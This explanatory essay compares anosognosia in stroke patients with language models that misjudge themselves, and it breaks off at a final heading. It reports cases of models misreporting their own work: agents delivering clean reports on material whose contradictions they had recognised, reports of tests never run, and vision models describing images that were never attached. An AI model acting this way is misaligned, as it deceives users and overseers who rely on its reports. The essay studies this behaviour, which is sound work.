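# Anosognosia and AI self-assessment: what patients unaware of their deficits can and cannot tell us about models that misjudge themselves

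## What anosognosia is, and why it is compared with AI

A doctor asks a patient whose left arm has been paralysed by a stroke, "Can you move your left arm?" The patient says yes. The doctor then says, "Please touch my hand with your left hand. Have you done it?" The patient says yes again, though the arm has not moved. These questions come from a standard interview. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, a 2014 experiment with 16 stroke patients, used it to separate those who knew about their paralysis from those who did not. Joseph Babinski, the French neurologist who named anosognosia, heard a similar answer more than a century ago. When he asked a patient to move her paralysed arm, she said, "Voilà, c'est fait" ("There, it's done").

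Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own deficit, caused by brain damage or disease. The name joins the Greek words for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". The best-known form is anosognosia for hemiplegia, the paralysis of one side of the body, but neurologists also describe it in people who have lost their sight, their memory or the ability to speak coherently. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports that patients with the hemiplegic form say they can raise the arm, stand, walk or climb stairs. They often still believe this after watching themselves fail. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (Holé, Reilly and colleagues, 2020) describes a 63-year-old man examined five weeks after his stroke. His only complaint was that he could not understand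 why nobody helped him get up to walk. When the doctor asked whether he could move his left hand, he took hold of it with his right and shook it hard.

### Ignorance, lying, denial and indifference

A patient with severe anosognosia can try to move a paralysed arm, fail, and still believe the arm is not paralysed. Someone who was unaware only because they had not yet tried to move it would learn of the paralysis from one attempt. *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke* (Azouvi and Peskine, 2012) describes patients who blame a failed movement on tiredness or lack of interest and keep believing they are not paralysed despite argument and demonstration. Some admit the weakness while the examiner is showing it to them, then deny it again a few minutes later.

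One of the first possibilities Babinski considered was that his patients were lying. He concluded that they were neither feigning nor concealing anything (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025, *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*). False accounts like theirs are usually called confabulation, which implies no intent to deceive.

Ordinary psychological denial is harder to separate from anosognosia. McGlynn and Schacter (1989), in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, used "defensive denial" for a patient who is in some sense aware of the deficit but unwilling to face it, and "anosognosia" for a patient who is unable to become aware of it. Both patients may say the same thing, and McGlynn and Schacter complained that nobody had developed an objective way to tell them apart. StatPearls' *Anosognosia*, a reference entry for clinicians, offers a rule of thumb that a person in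 psychological denial may acknowledge the deficit but play down its consequences and avoid treatment. This rule will misclassify some people, since Langer and Bogousslavsky cite anosognosic patients who eventually acknowledged their paralysis but still denied that it limited them.

Babinski also coined the word anosodiaphoria for patients who know about their paralysis but do not seem to mind it. A 69-year-old woman in the study by Holé and colleagues never brought up her arm herself. When pressed, she admitted that it was hard to get moving, "but anyway I'm not left-handed". This indifference is about as common as anosognosia itself. In one series of 171 consecutive patients, summarised by Azouvi and Peskine, doctors found it two to three days after the stroke in 27% of patients with right-hemisphere strokes and 2% of those with left-hemisphere strokes. The 2025 review *Anosognosia for motor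 deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* puts anosodiaphoria at the mild end of a range that runs up to complete unawareness, but McGlynn and Schacter warn against equating it with anosognosia, because a flat emotional response does not imply that the patient is unaware of anything. Their distinction is more helpful here because it separates what a person knows from what the person does about it.

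### From Anton to cognitive theory

Anosognosia was described long before it was named. About two thousand years ago, Seneca wrote of a woman who had suddenly gone blind, did not know it, and kept asking her keeper to take her out, saying the house was dark. Medical reports began in 1885, when Constantin von Monakow briefly mentioned two patients who were unaware of their blindness. Gabriel Anton gave the first detailed account in 1899, describing a 56-year-old woman who was completely blind and unaware of it. Denial of blindness after damage to the visual cortex is now called Anton's syndrome. In 1898, Arnold Pick had reported a patient who was unaware of a left-sided paralysis.

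Babinski presented his two cases to the French Neurological Society on 11 June 1914. The first woman never mentioned her paralysis, and when he asked her to move her left arm she stayed silent and still, "as if the request concerned someone else". He excluded patients with marked mental decline so that nobody could attribute the unawareness to general confusion. Later doctors were less sure that the two were separate. In 1950 Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn studied 22 brain-tumour patients who denied various defects, and found disorientation and confabulation in every one. They later argued that such patients deny an illness they cannot tolerate. According to Langer and Bogousslavsky, such emotional explanations dominated the field for more than three decades.

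The 1989 review by McGlynn and Schacter brought together a century of observations on seven conditions, including hemiplegia, Anton's syndrome, amnesia, dementia and aphasia (the loss of language), and proposed one theoretical framework for all of them. It shifted attention to what unawareness can show about how healthy people keep track of their own mental functions. The review also criticized many studies for never defining anosognosia, relying on the doctor's impression, and lacking a comparison group of patients with similar damage who knew about their deficits.

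### How common it is, and how it changes

Published rates of anosognosia after stroke vary widely. StatPearls gives 10% to 18% of patients with weakness on one side, and Beccherle and colleagues give a range from 15% to 54.1%. Much of the variation comes from how strictly examiners define anosognosia. Bernhard Baier and Hans-Otto Karnath tested 128 patients soon after a stroke and found anosognosia in 23% of them on the usual scale. That scale also counts patients who don't mention their paralysis but admit it as soon as they are asked about the limb. Baier and Karnath thought these patients were closer to ordinary aware patients and may just have been preoccupied with something else. Excluding them lowered the rate to 10%.

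Most recorded cases come from damage to the right side of the brain, which paralyses the left side of the body. In a Copenhagen study of 566 unselected stroke patients, anosognosia occurred in 36% of those with right-hemisphere strokes and 9% of those with left-hemisphere strokes. Some of this difference could arise because left-hemisphere damage often takes away speech, so patients who might deny a paralysis cannot be interviewed. Azouvi and Peskine address this problem with evidence from a procedure in which doctors inject a barbiturate into one carotid artery to put half of the brain briefly to sleep. Of 31 people injected on each side, 30 denied the resulting weakness after the right-sided injection and 15 after the left-sided one. The asymmetry therefore looks real, but it is probably smaller than it appears in interviews, because tests that depend less on speech find more left-hemisphere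 cases.

Researchers have not found a single area of the right hemisphere that is responsible for anosognosia. Large strokes are more likely to cause it than small ones. A meta-analysis by Lorenzo Pia and colleagues found that combined damage to the frontal and parietal lobes was the most frequent pattern, and that 41% of the patients had damage to structures beneath the cortex. Studies that compared patients with and without anosognosia have implicated different areas. One implicated the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, and another implicated the insula, a fold of cortex that helps the brain represent the state of the body. Beccherle and colleagues report that researchers generally agree the damage affects a network.

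Most patients recover their awareness, often long before they regain use of the limb. Roland Vocat and colleagues followed 58 people with right-hemisphere strokes and found anosognosia in 32% at three days, 18% at one week and 5% at six months. An older series found slower recovery, with a median of 11 weeks. In a few cases anosognosia persists. One 85-year-old woman with no general loss of reasoning, memory or language still denied her paralysis long after her stroke and told elaborate stories of excursions she said she had made. Awareness can also come and go within a single day.

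Vocat's group found that the best predictor of anosognosia at three days was loss of the sense of where the limbs are. Later, the best predictors were disorientation and neglect (a failure to attend to one side of space, usually the left). Patients who give the same answer to the same question may therefore do so for different reasons at different times.

### One deficit denied, another admitted

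Anosognosia is often selective. One of Babinski's patients, asked what was wrong with her, named a backache and phlebitis but denied her paralysis. McGlynn and Schacter retell the case of a 76-year-old woman who was well aware that her memory was failing and that her left arm was paralysed, but denied that her left leg was paralysed too. Another patient was unaware of his paralysis but complained bitterly about everything else.

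In a group study of 206 patients with neglect, unawareness of paralysis, of visual loss and of the neglect itself correlated only weakly. Anthony Marcel and colleagues found double dissociations between unawareness of paralysis, of lost sensation and of a missing part of the visual field. For each pair of these deficits, some patients were aware of the first but not the second, and others the reverse. If a single mechanism monitored all abilities, damage to it should cause unawareness of every deficit at once. These findings suggest instead that the brain has several monitoring systems, each covering different abilities.

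Alternatively, a single central system could depend on separate lines of information from vision, movement and memory, and a stroke might cut one line and spare the rest. Langer and Bogousslavsky list both designs among the proposals still under consideration. The side of the brain affected may also matter. A 2023 review, *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, argues that patients tend not to recognise right-hemisphere damage of any kind, and that paralysis is only one example. Under either design, however, a patient's awareness of one deficit is a poor guide to their awareness of another, so an examiner has to ask about each.

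### How a language model comes to describe itself

Language models also make fluent but false statements about themselves, sometimes despite having evidence to the contrary. The origin of these statements helps explain why people compare the models with patients.

A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of writing. People wrote most of that text, largely about what people can do, and some of it describes earlier AI systems. Developers then reward or correct the model's answers in a stage called post-training, where it typically learns its name, its maker and a way of talking about its abilities. Neither stage requires the model to examine itself. It can become likely to produce a sentence such as "I can read spreadsheets" because similar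 sentences were common in the training text or earned a reward.

In use, the model also has a context, which is the text, and sometimes the images, that it can read while composing an answer. The context may include the developer's instructions, a list of available tools, the user's messages and any attached files. If a user asks about a spreadsheet that is attached, the file itself is evidence for the model's answer "yes, I have it." If the user forgot to attach it, the only evidence for "no" is the file's absence, and the user's question presupposes that the file exists.

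A model working as an agent uses tools over many steps, for example to search files, edit code and run tests. The surrounding software keeps a transcript of all messages, tool calls and results. The model generates its final report the same way it generates other text. The model may draw on the transcript, most or all of which is usually in its context, but nothing in this process ensures that every sentence in the report matches the transcript.

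A model might also draw on its own internal state, much as a healthy person feels an arm hanging limp. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested this with quantisation, which the context does not reveal. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but can degrade performance. They made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four openly available 16-bit models. They then asked every version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantised and how many bits its weights had, using 240 question patterns with the answer options shuffled. The 8-bit versions answered much as the 16-bit originals did. Some 4-bit versions answered differently but erratically, which Izawa and colleagues attribute to general deterioration. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations, distinguished the three versions with nearly 100%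 accuracy just after the first quantised layer and through the middle layers. In the final third of the layers, its accuracy dropped but stayed above 80%.

So the model had the information but did not use it in its answers. In this respect it resembles a patient with anosognosia, but its deficit is much harder for others to see than a paralysed arm. The quantised models' text was so close to the originals' that a classifier trained to sort it into the three versions was right less than 40% of the time, where guessing would score 33%.

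### Three failures, and the question they raise

False self-reports by models fall into three groups. A model overestimates an ability when it predicts that it will solve a problem and then fails to. Researchers can check such predictions against its actual success rate. A model misreports a limit when it wrongly describes the conditions it is working under, such as its bit-width, its tools, or whether it has received an image. Researchers can check these descriptions against how the system was set up. A model invents an action when it reports having run a test that it never ran, which researchers can check against the transcript.

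Patients make comparable errors, and can make one without the others. A patient may admit difficulty moving the left hand and still claim to manage daily life without trouble. The interview quoted at the start has a grade for patients who correctly report that they did not reach the examiner's hand but deny that anything is wrong with the arm. Likewise, a model's accuracy in one kind of self-assessment is weak evidence of its accuracy in the others, so each has to be tested.

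Some AI failures resemble anosognosia but fit a different term. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) examined runs in which several AI agents divided a task among themselves and delivered a clean-looking report on material that contained contradictions. The paper calls this anosodiaphoria, which is indifference to a known deficit, because the models' own words showed that they had recognised the defect. It does not claim that language models have feelings. Likewise, calling a model "unaware" here means that its report leaves out or contradicts a fact about itself, and implies nothing about consciousness.

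Similar behaviour in patients and models may or may not have a similar cause. Two theories of anosognosia suggest possible causes. On the monitoring account, the comparison between intended and actual performance fails. On the belief-updating account, patients may notice their failures but not revise their beliefs about their abilities. A model making the same false claim as a patient is weak evidence for either cause, since even two patients may deny a paralysis for different reasons. Interventions are a better test, because if the two false reports have the same cause, whatever corrects the patient's should have a counterpart that corrects the model's.

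## How unawareness is measured

Researchers need before-and-after scores to tell whether a treatment has made a patient more aware of a paralysis, or whether a change in training has made a model's self-reports more accurate. Clinicians have had such scores since 1978, when John Cutting scored patients' answers to a bedside interview, but they have argued ever since about what should count as unawareness.

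### Graded interviews

Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published one of the most widely used scales in 1986. The examiner starts with a general question about the patient's complaints and becomes more pointed. The score records how much prompting the patient needed:

- 0: the patient mentions the paralysis in answer to the general question.
- 1: the patient mentions it only when the examiner asks about the strength of the limbs.
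- 2: the patient admits it only after the examiner has demonstrated it.
- 3: the patient never admits it.

Ten years later Anna Berti and colleagues published the more structured interview that asks patients to touch the examiner's hand. The examiner first asks "Where are we?" and "Why are you in the hospital?", then asks about the left arm and the left leg. According to *The Motor Unawareness Assessment (MUNA)*, by Moro, Besharati and colleagues, a patient who fully acknowledges the paralysis scores 0, one who denies it but admits not having reached the hand scores 1, and one who denies it and claims to have reached the hand scores 2. Bisiach's scale would normally give both of the last two patients a 3, although only the second is wrong about what happened seconds ago.

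Todd Feinberg's questionnaire, from *Illusory limb movements in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2000), has ten questions about the arm's movement and sensation. The examiner scores each answer 0 for awareness, 0.5 for partial awareness and 1 for denial. The total allows finer grades than a four-point scale, but it can hide the pattern of answers. A patient who gives five denials and five fully aware answers scores 5, the same as a patient who shows partial awareness on all ten questions.

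Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who are asked the same questions repeatedly may learn the expected answers and seem to have recovered. Some answers don't fit any grade, as when a patient admits that the arm is weak but blames arthritis or an old operation. Moro and colleagues give these patients 1.5 on Bisiach's scale and count them as anosognosic.

### Where to draw the line

Bisiach's grade 1 has caused the most trouble. Baier and Karnath stopped counting it as anosognosia in *Incidence and diagnosis of anosognosia for hemiparesis revisited* (2004), which cut the rate in their sample from 23% to 10%. They did so because 94% of these "mild" cases had answered the general question by naming some other problem, such as slurred speech, a drooping eyelid or a headache. These patients' weakness was also significantly milder than that of the patients who denied it even when asked about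 the limb.

In *Anosognosia for hemiparesis and hemiplegia*, Karnath and Baier relabel Bisiach's scale. Scores of 0 and 1 become "no anosognosia", and scores of 2 and 3 become grades I and II. Earlier studies had reported rates of anosognosia from 17% to 58%. With the stricter cut-off, Baier and Karnath found rates of 10% to 18% in unselected samples of patients soon after a stroke.

The effect is easiest to see within a single group. Vocat, Staub and colleagues, in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), tested 50 patients about three days after a right-hemisphere stroke. The share who count as unaware depends on the criterion:

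| Criterion | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Bisiach score of 3 | 18% |
| Bisiach score of 2 or 3 | 32% |
| Any score above 0 on an expanded Feinberg scale | 44% |
| Any Bisiach score above 0 | 50% |
| Overestimates own performance on specific tasks | 69% |

The last row comes from a different kind of question, in which Vocat and colleagues asked patients to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could drink from a glass and comb their hair with the left hand, and applaud and open a bottle with both hands. Only 16% gave a plausible estimate, meaning one within about a point of the clinician's. Many patients who admit to a weak arm therefore still expect to open a bottle with it. No patient overestimated what they could do with the healthy right hand alone.

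Which of these percentages is most useful depends on the purpose. A nurse worried about falls would want the loosest criterion, while a researcher looking for the brain damage that causes unawareness might prefer a strict one. For most of their analysis, Vocat and colleagues used no cutoff and instead put the Bisiach and Feinberg scores on a common scale and averaged them.

### Self-ratings against someone else's

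Ratings like these lead naturally to a discrepancy score:

discrepancy score = self-rating − outside rating

If a patient rates her ability to open a bottle at 8 out of 10 and her therapist rates it at 1, her discrepancy score is +7. A patient who judged himself accurately would score near 0, and one who underestimated himself would have a negative score.

The best-known instrument of this kind is the VATAm, the Visual-Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment, which Sergio Della Sala and colleagues introduced in *Vata-m* (2009). They argued that interviews depend too much on language. In the VATAm, the patient looks at drawings of eight two-handed and four two-legged actions and rates how difficult each would be, from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe problem). A carer rates the patient on the same actions. Higher ratings mean more difficulty, so the examiner subtracts the patient's total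 from the carer's, and a positive score still means the patient overestimates their ability. Extra drawings show one-handed actions and impossible ones, and the answers are not usable if the patient claims to have no difficulty with an impossible action.

For the arm questions alone, scores can run from −24 to +24. *Temporal judgments of actions following unilateral brain damage* classes unawareness as mild from 3.3 to 8, moderate up to 16 and severe above that. The upper two boundaries correspond to an average disagreement of one and two points per drawing. The lowest boundary is above zero because even two careful observers will disagree a little. *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT*, which adapts the test to patients who have lost the ability to use everyday tools, shows how such a threshold can be calculated. Two experimenters rated the same ten patients,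 a small sample for this purpose. Their totals differed by −0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.64. The mean plus two standard deviations is 5.18, which the researchers rounded to 5. To be classed as unaware, a patient therefore has to disagree with the examiner by more than two examiners would normally disagree with each other.

Subtracting one rating from the other also loses information. Take two more invented patients, scored on the eight arm drawings. Ann's carer gives her 24, the maximum difficulty on every task, and she gives herself 14. Bill's carer gives him 10, and he gives himself 0. Both have a discrepancy of 10, which is moderate anosognosia. But Ann can do almost nothing with two hands and knows she would struggle, while Bill can do a good deal and admits no difficulty. A third patient whose carer gave a total of 6 could not have a discrepancy above 6, however unaware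 he was. Studies therefore need to report both ratings alongside the difference.

The score also depends on the outside rating being correct. *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia*, a study of early Alzheimer's disease, treats the informant's answers as the "standard-of-truth". If an exhausted husband exaggerates his wife's difficulty by one point on each of the eight drawings, she could judge herself perfectly and still score +8, at the top of the mild band. A relative who plays down the problems would hide real unawareness.

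One remedy is to use several measures. In *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, clinicians rated each patient's insight, patients and carers separately answered the same 30 questions, and patients rated their own performance on neuropsychological tests. Comparing patients' self-ratings with their test results doesn't require a carer, but it shows only how well they judge themselves on tests, which may differ from how they judge themselves at home.

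Speech problems also distort estimates of how common unawareness is. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* summarises a comparison that Gianna Cocchini and colleagues made in 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage. They had to exclude 22 from a verbal interview, and found 2 of the remaining 20 (10%) unaware. With the VATAm they excluded only 12, and found 12 of the remaining 30 (40%) unaware. Unless all ten of the additional patients were unaware, the VATAm must also have identified some whom the interview had judged aware. Part of the increase therefore probably comes from asking about specific tasks, and not from including more patients with speech problems.

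Even two tests about specific tasks can disagree. Beccherle and colleagues describe a test in which patients see pairs of everyday actions and choose the easier one. Of 73 patients, 31% had a distorted view of what would be difficult for them, though they judged the difficulty of the actions in general as well as healthy people did. Some patients did well on this test and badly on the VATAm, and others did the reverse.

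### The same measures for models

With a model, nobody has to rely on a carer. Researchers can ask it how likely it is to succeed, run it on the tasks and count. Graders make mistakes, but they can usually check an answer to a factual question more reliably than a relative can judge how someone manages at home. The counterpart of the discrepancy score is then

overestimation = average predicted success − actual success rate

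A model that predicts 90% and gets 70% right overestimates itself by 20 percentage points. This average can hide errors in opposite directions, so researchers also measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual rate of success. They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's confidence with its results:

calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |cᵢ − aᵢ|

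N is the number of answers, nᵢ is the number in group i, cᵢ is the average confidence in that group, and aᵢ is the share of its answers that are correct. The vertical bars drop any minus sign, so overconfidence in one group cannot cancel underconfidence in another.

Neither measure shows whether the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, an ability called discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

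The four models in this table are invented. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Overestimation | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| C | 95% on its 70 right answers, 85% on its 30 wrong ones | 22 points | 29 points | 1.00 |
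| D | 90% on 50 questions (25 right), 50% on 50 (45 right) | 0 | 40 points | 0.26 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so a user who wanted to double-check the doubtful ones would have to check all 100. Model C scores much worse on the first two measures, but a user who noticed that its "85%" answers were wrong could catch every mistake. Rescaling Model C's confidence would fix the problem, while rescaling Model A's would not help identify its errors. Model D predicts its total score exactly but is most confident where it does worst.

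Like the overestimation score, a patient's total on the VATAm does not show whether the patient knows which tasks are hardest.

### Models that set their own limits

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, tested self-knowledge without an answer key. They asked each of five models to write 450 tasks that it could do and 450 that it could not. The tasks covered the limits of the model's skill, missing or incoherent context, ambiguity, ethics, and time (for example, events after its training data ended). After removing malformed tasks, they gave 400 of each kind back to the model that wrote them, which could either attempt each task or declare it infeasible and choose a reason from a list.

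The models were self-consistent at most 80% of the time, a figure GPT-4o reached with an elaborate prompt and Mistral Large with a plain one. Averaged over both prompts, the five models ranged from 71% to 78%. The paper's abstract misstates this result, saying that models are unsure of their capabilities "more than 80% of the time", when they were in fact inconsistent at least 20% of the time.

Even 20% probably overstates the models' uncertainty about what they can do, because Kale and Nadadur counted a task as a disagreement if the model called it infeasible both times but gave different reasons. The most revealing failures were in tasks that lacked usable context. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an impossible task that asked for a function to be debugged but supplied only the word "ERROR" as code. When Mistral Large was given its own tasks of this type, it rejected only 17% of them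 for the original reason and either attempted the others or raised a different objection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 83% of its own for the original reason.

Kale and Nadadur also calculated a "confidence balance" from two rates: the share of supposedly feasible tasks that the model later rejected (overconfidence) and the share of supposedly infeasible tasks that it later attempted (conservatism). They subtracted the second from the first and divided by the larger. On the limits of skill, the average was 0.90, which they read as strong overconfidence. But the division makes that hard to interpret, because a model that attempted none of its "infeasible" tasks would score 1, the maximum, whether it rejected 2% of its "feasible" tasks or 60%.

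A more basic limit is that the experiment measures consistency. Kale and Nadadur did not score whether the models succeeded at the tasks they attempted. A patient with severe anosognosia might do very well on a test like this, because he would list raising his left arm among the things he can do and, when asked to raise it, claim that he had.

### Confidence inferred from choices

Some clinical tests do not use the patient's opinion. Moro and colleagues include three such items in their 40-item battery, one of which is to pick up a tray of glasses. A patient who grips the middle of the tray with one hand is acting as someone who knows about the paralysis would.

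*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, applied similar reasoning to 17 models. Ackerman took the idea from research in which animals can decline a trial when they are unsure. He never asked the models how confident they were, because a model's statements about itself may only echo its training text.

He first tested each model on 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, and recorded which it got right. In the Delegate Game, the model could answer a question itself or pass it to a simulated teammate, and the goal was to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt included 50 earlier questions with the teammate's results, so the model could estimate the teammate's accuracy. A model that can partly recognize which questions it gets wrong should pass those to the teammate.

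A model might also hand over questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, many models still showed a significant but weak link between their earlier results and their choices. On a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one, the highest value across all models and question sets was 0.3.

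A low score here has several possible causes. The model may have little information about its own accuracy. Where Ackerman could see the probabilities a model assigned to its possible answers, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.5 to 0.75. When he compared the model's choices with the uncertainty in those probabilities instead of with correctness, the link rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. The model may also be reluctant to delegate. Some models hardly ever did so, even when the teammate had a perfect record. OpenAI's models were especially prone to this, and Ackerman suspects that post-training instilled it. Choices to delegate therefore reflect habits as well as knowledge, though they are harder to fake than statements.

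Several models also misjudged which questions they could answer well, delegating more often when the answer was a number even though they did better than average on those questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that scored higher with its teammate than either did alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

A second game tested whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To allow for random changes, he compared the results with a version in which he told the model that its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often than in the comparison on both multiple-choice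 sets in a way he could not explain by guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise.

Newer and stronger models tended to do better in both games. The most recent ones in the study date from August 2025, so current models may well score higher. But GPT-4o Mini, a small model even in 2024, passed every check in the second game while larger ones did not. Ackerman concludes that knowing whether one will be right and knowing what one will answer are separate skills, and that the second is rarer.

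## Denied blindness, and models that describe missing images

An 83-year-old woman arrived at a hospital stroke unit after collapsing at home. She was clearly blind and walked into objects, but she insisted she could see the things around her. When staff asked her about the doctor's tie, she answered quickly and wrongly. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan diagnosed this denial of blindness as Anton's syndrome in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (2009).

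She denied that anything was wrong with her sight, but she felt for the cutlery on her meal tray and accepted help with walking and eating. Near the end of her stay she asked a nurse to light some candles because the room seemed dark, blaming the room as Seneca's blind woman had done. Her doctors took the request as a sign that she had begun to perceive some light.

### Blindness with healthy eyes

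A brain scan showed recent strokes in her right occipital lobe and in the left occipital and parietal lobes. The occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, contain the visual cortex. Each side handles the opposite half of the visual field, so complete blindness requires damage to both.

Her pupils still reacted to light because that reflex runs from the eye to the brainstem and back, bypassing the cortex. Working pupils and healthy retinas in a person who cannot see therefore point to damage further back. Doctors can confirm this by testing responses that need the cortex. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who did not blink when something moved suddenly towards his eyes. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (Zukić, Sinanović and colleagues, 2014) reports a 76-year-old man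 whose visual cortex showed no electrical response to visual stimulation.

The 76-year-old had two strokes in quick succession. He lost the left half of his visual field after the first, on the right, and gradually went blind after the second, on the left. Staff first noticed when he asked someone to open a door that was wide open. When they asked him where the door was, he pointed in the wrong direction. He was still denying his blindness when he left hospital.

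Damage to both occipital lobes does not always lead to denial of blindness, even in the same person. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* (Yew, Abdul halim and colleagues, 2014) describes a 57-year-old man who had lost his sight to strokes on both sides five years earlier. He could then perceive only light, and he did not deny his blindness. Within six months he could watch television and read with glasses. Then a new stroke left him able to detect a moving hand and little else, which is slightly better than perceiving only light. This time he claimed he could see. He could not name the objects doctors showed him, and he said he could see the floor but was not sure of its colour. He blamed his trouble walking on a weak body, although his limbs had normal strength. When he went home a week later, his eyesight was unchanged, but he no longer denied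 the loss.

His awareness therefore changed twice in ways that his eyesight does not explain. The second stroke probably disrupted something besides vision, and it recovered within days, but Yew and colleagues do not identify what it was.

### Why a blind person might claim to see

Anton himself suggested a disconnection. On this view, the stroke cuts the damaged visual areas off from the areas that produce speech, which then produce answers without visual input. Zukić and colleagues suspect that the usual cause is damage to the parietal lobe's white matter, the fibres that link brain regions. Disconnection would explain fluent, wrong answers about a tie, but it is less able to explain why a patient who keeps bumping into furniture, and can feel it, doesn't work out that she is blind.

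A second proposal is that the stroke damages a visual monitor, a part of the visual association areas that normally assesses incoming signals and sends the result to the rest of the brain. Without the monitor, the brain doesn't detect that the signals have stopped. Many of these patients do have damage to the association areas as well as to the primary visual cortex.

Patients might also mistake imagery for sight. Some visual signals reach the temporal and parietal lobes by an older route through the midbrain, which may keep working after the main route fails. The monitor could then treat these signals, or images the brain generates, as real vision. Zukić and colleagues wondered whether their patient was hallucinating, because he sometimes became agitated and talked to himself. But vivid imagery cannot be enough to cause denial. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people with failing eyesight see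 elaborate scenes of unfamiliar people and buildings but know they are not real.

The last proposed explanation is memory loss or general confusion. A patient who forgot every collision would not accumulate evidence that she was blind. This may contribute in some cases, but Maddula and colleagues' patient had only mild dementia, and Yew and colleagues' patient knew the time, the place and who he was. The 61-year-old man could name the hospital and the month, yet when his doctors showed him scissors, he reported seeing a white coat. He also misnamed a watch and, when corrected, insisted that he had named it correctly. However, Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out delirium, so this man's case is weaker evidence against general confusion.

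According to Ferreira and colleagues, current models of denied blindness combine two steps. The brain has to detect that vision is worse than expected, then revise the person's belief that they can see. The monitoring account places the failure in the first step and the belief-updating account in the second. Either way, the patient still expects to see, and confabulation may fill the gap with whatever fits that expectation. A white coat is an ordinary thing to see from a hospital bed, so the man's answer looks more like a guess from context than a distorted view of scissors. The evidence for all these proposals is thin. A systematic review in 2024 covered only 72 cases of Anton's syndrome, and bedside reports like these rarely include the standardised tests that would distinguish one cause from another.

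### Questions about images that nobody attached

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates, birds and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions to leading models without any images. An honest reply would point out that the image was missing.

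Instead, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage and distinguish it from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input. In a mirage, the model invents the whole input. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide.

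Another model, GPT-5, scored each reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as evaluations commonly do, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models produced fewer mirages in ordinary chat apps than through the programming interface developers use, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the apps' rates to similar levels.

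The medical images that Gemini-3-Pro invented tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked it to describe and diagnose a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. The prompt encouraged this by stating that one image was attached and asking for a final diagnosis. The test covered only one model, and GPT-5, asked elsewhere in the study to interpret a missing chest X-ray, reported nothing abnormal.

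Mirages can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images, and found that the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. This figure makes the tests look worse than they are because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images would keep more than 60% of its accuracy by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues' counts for three of the tests and three of the models also work out lower, at 47% to 75%.

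Besides chance, the wording of the questions must give away many of the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading vision model, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. A model that answers from the wording and then describes an image that fits its answer will often be right, and readers can't tell from its score or its explanation that it had no image.

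### Telling the model that the image is missing

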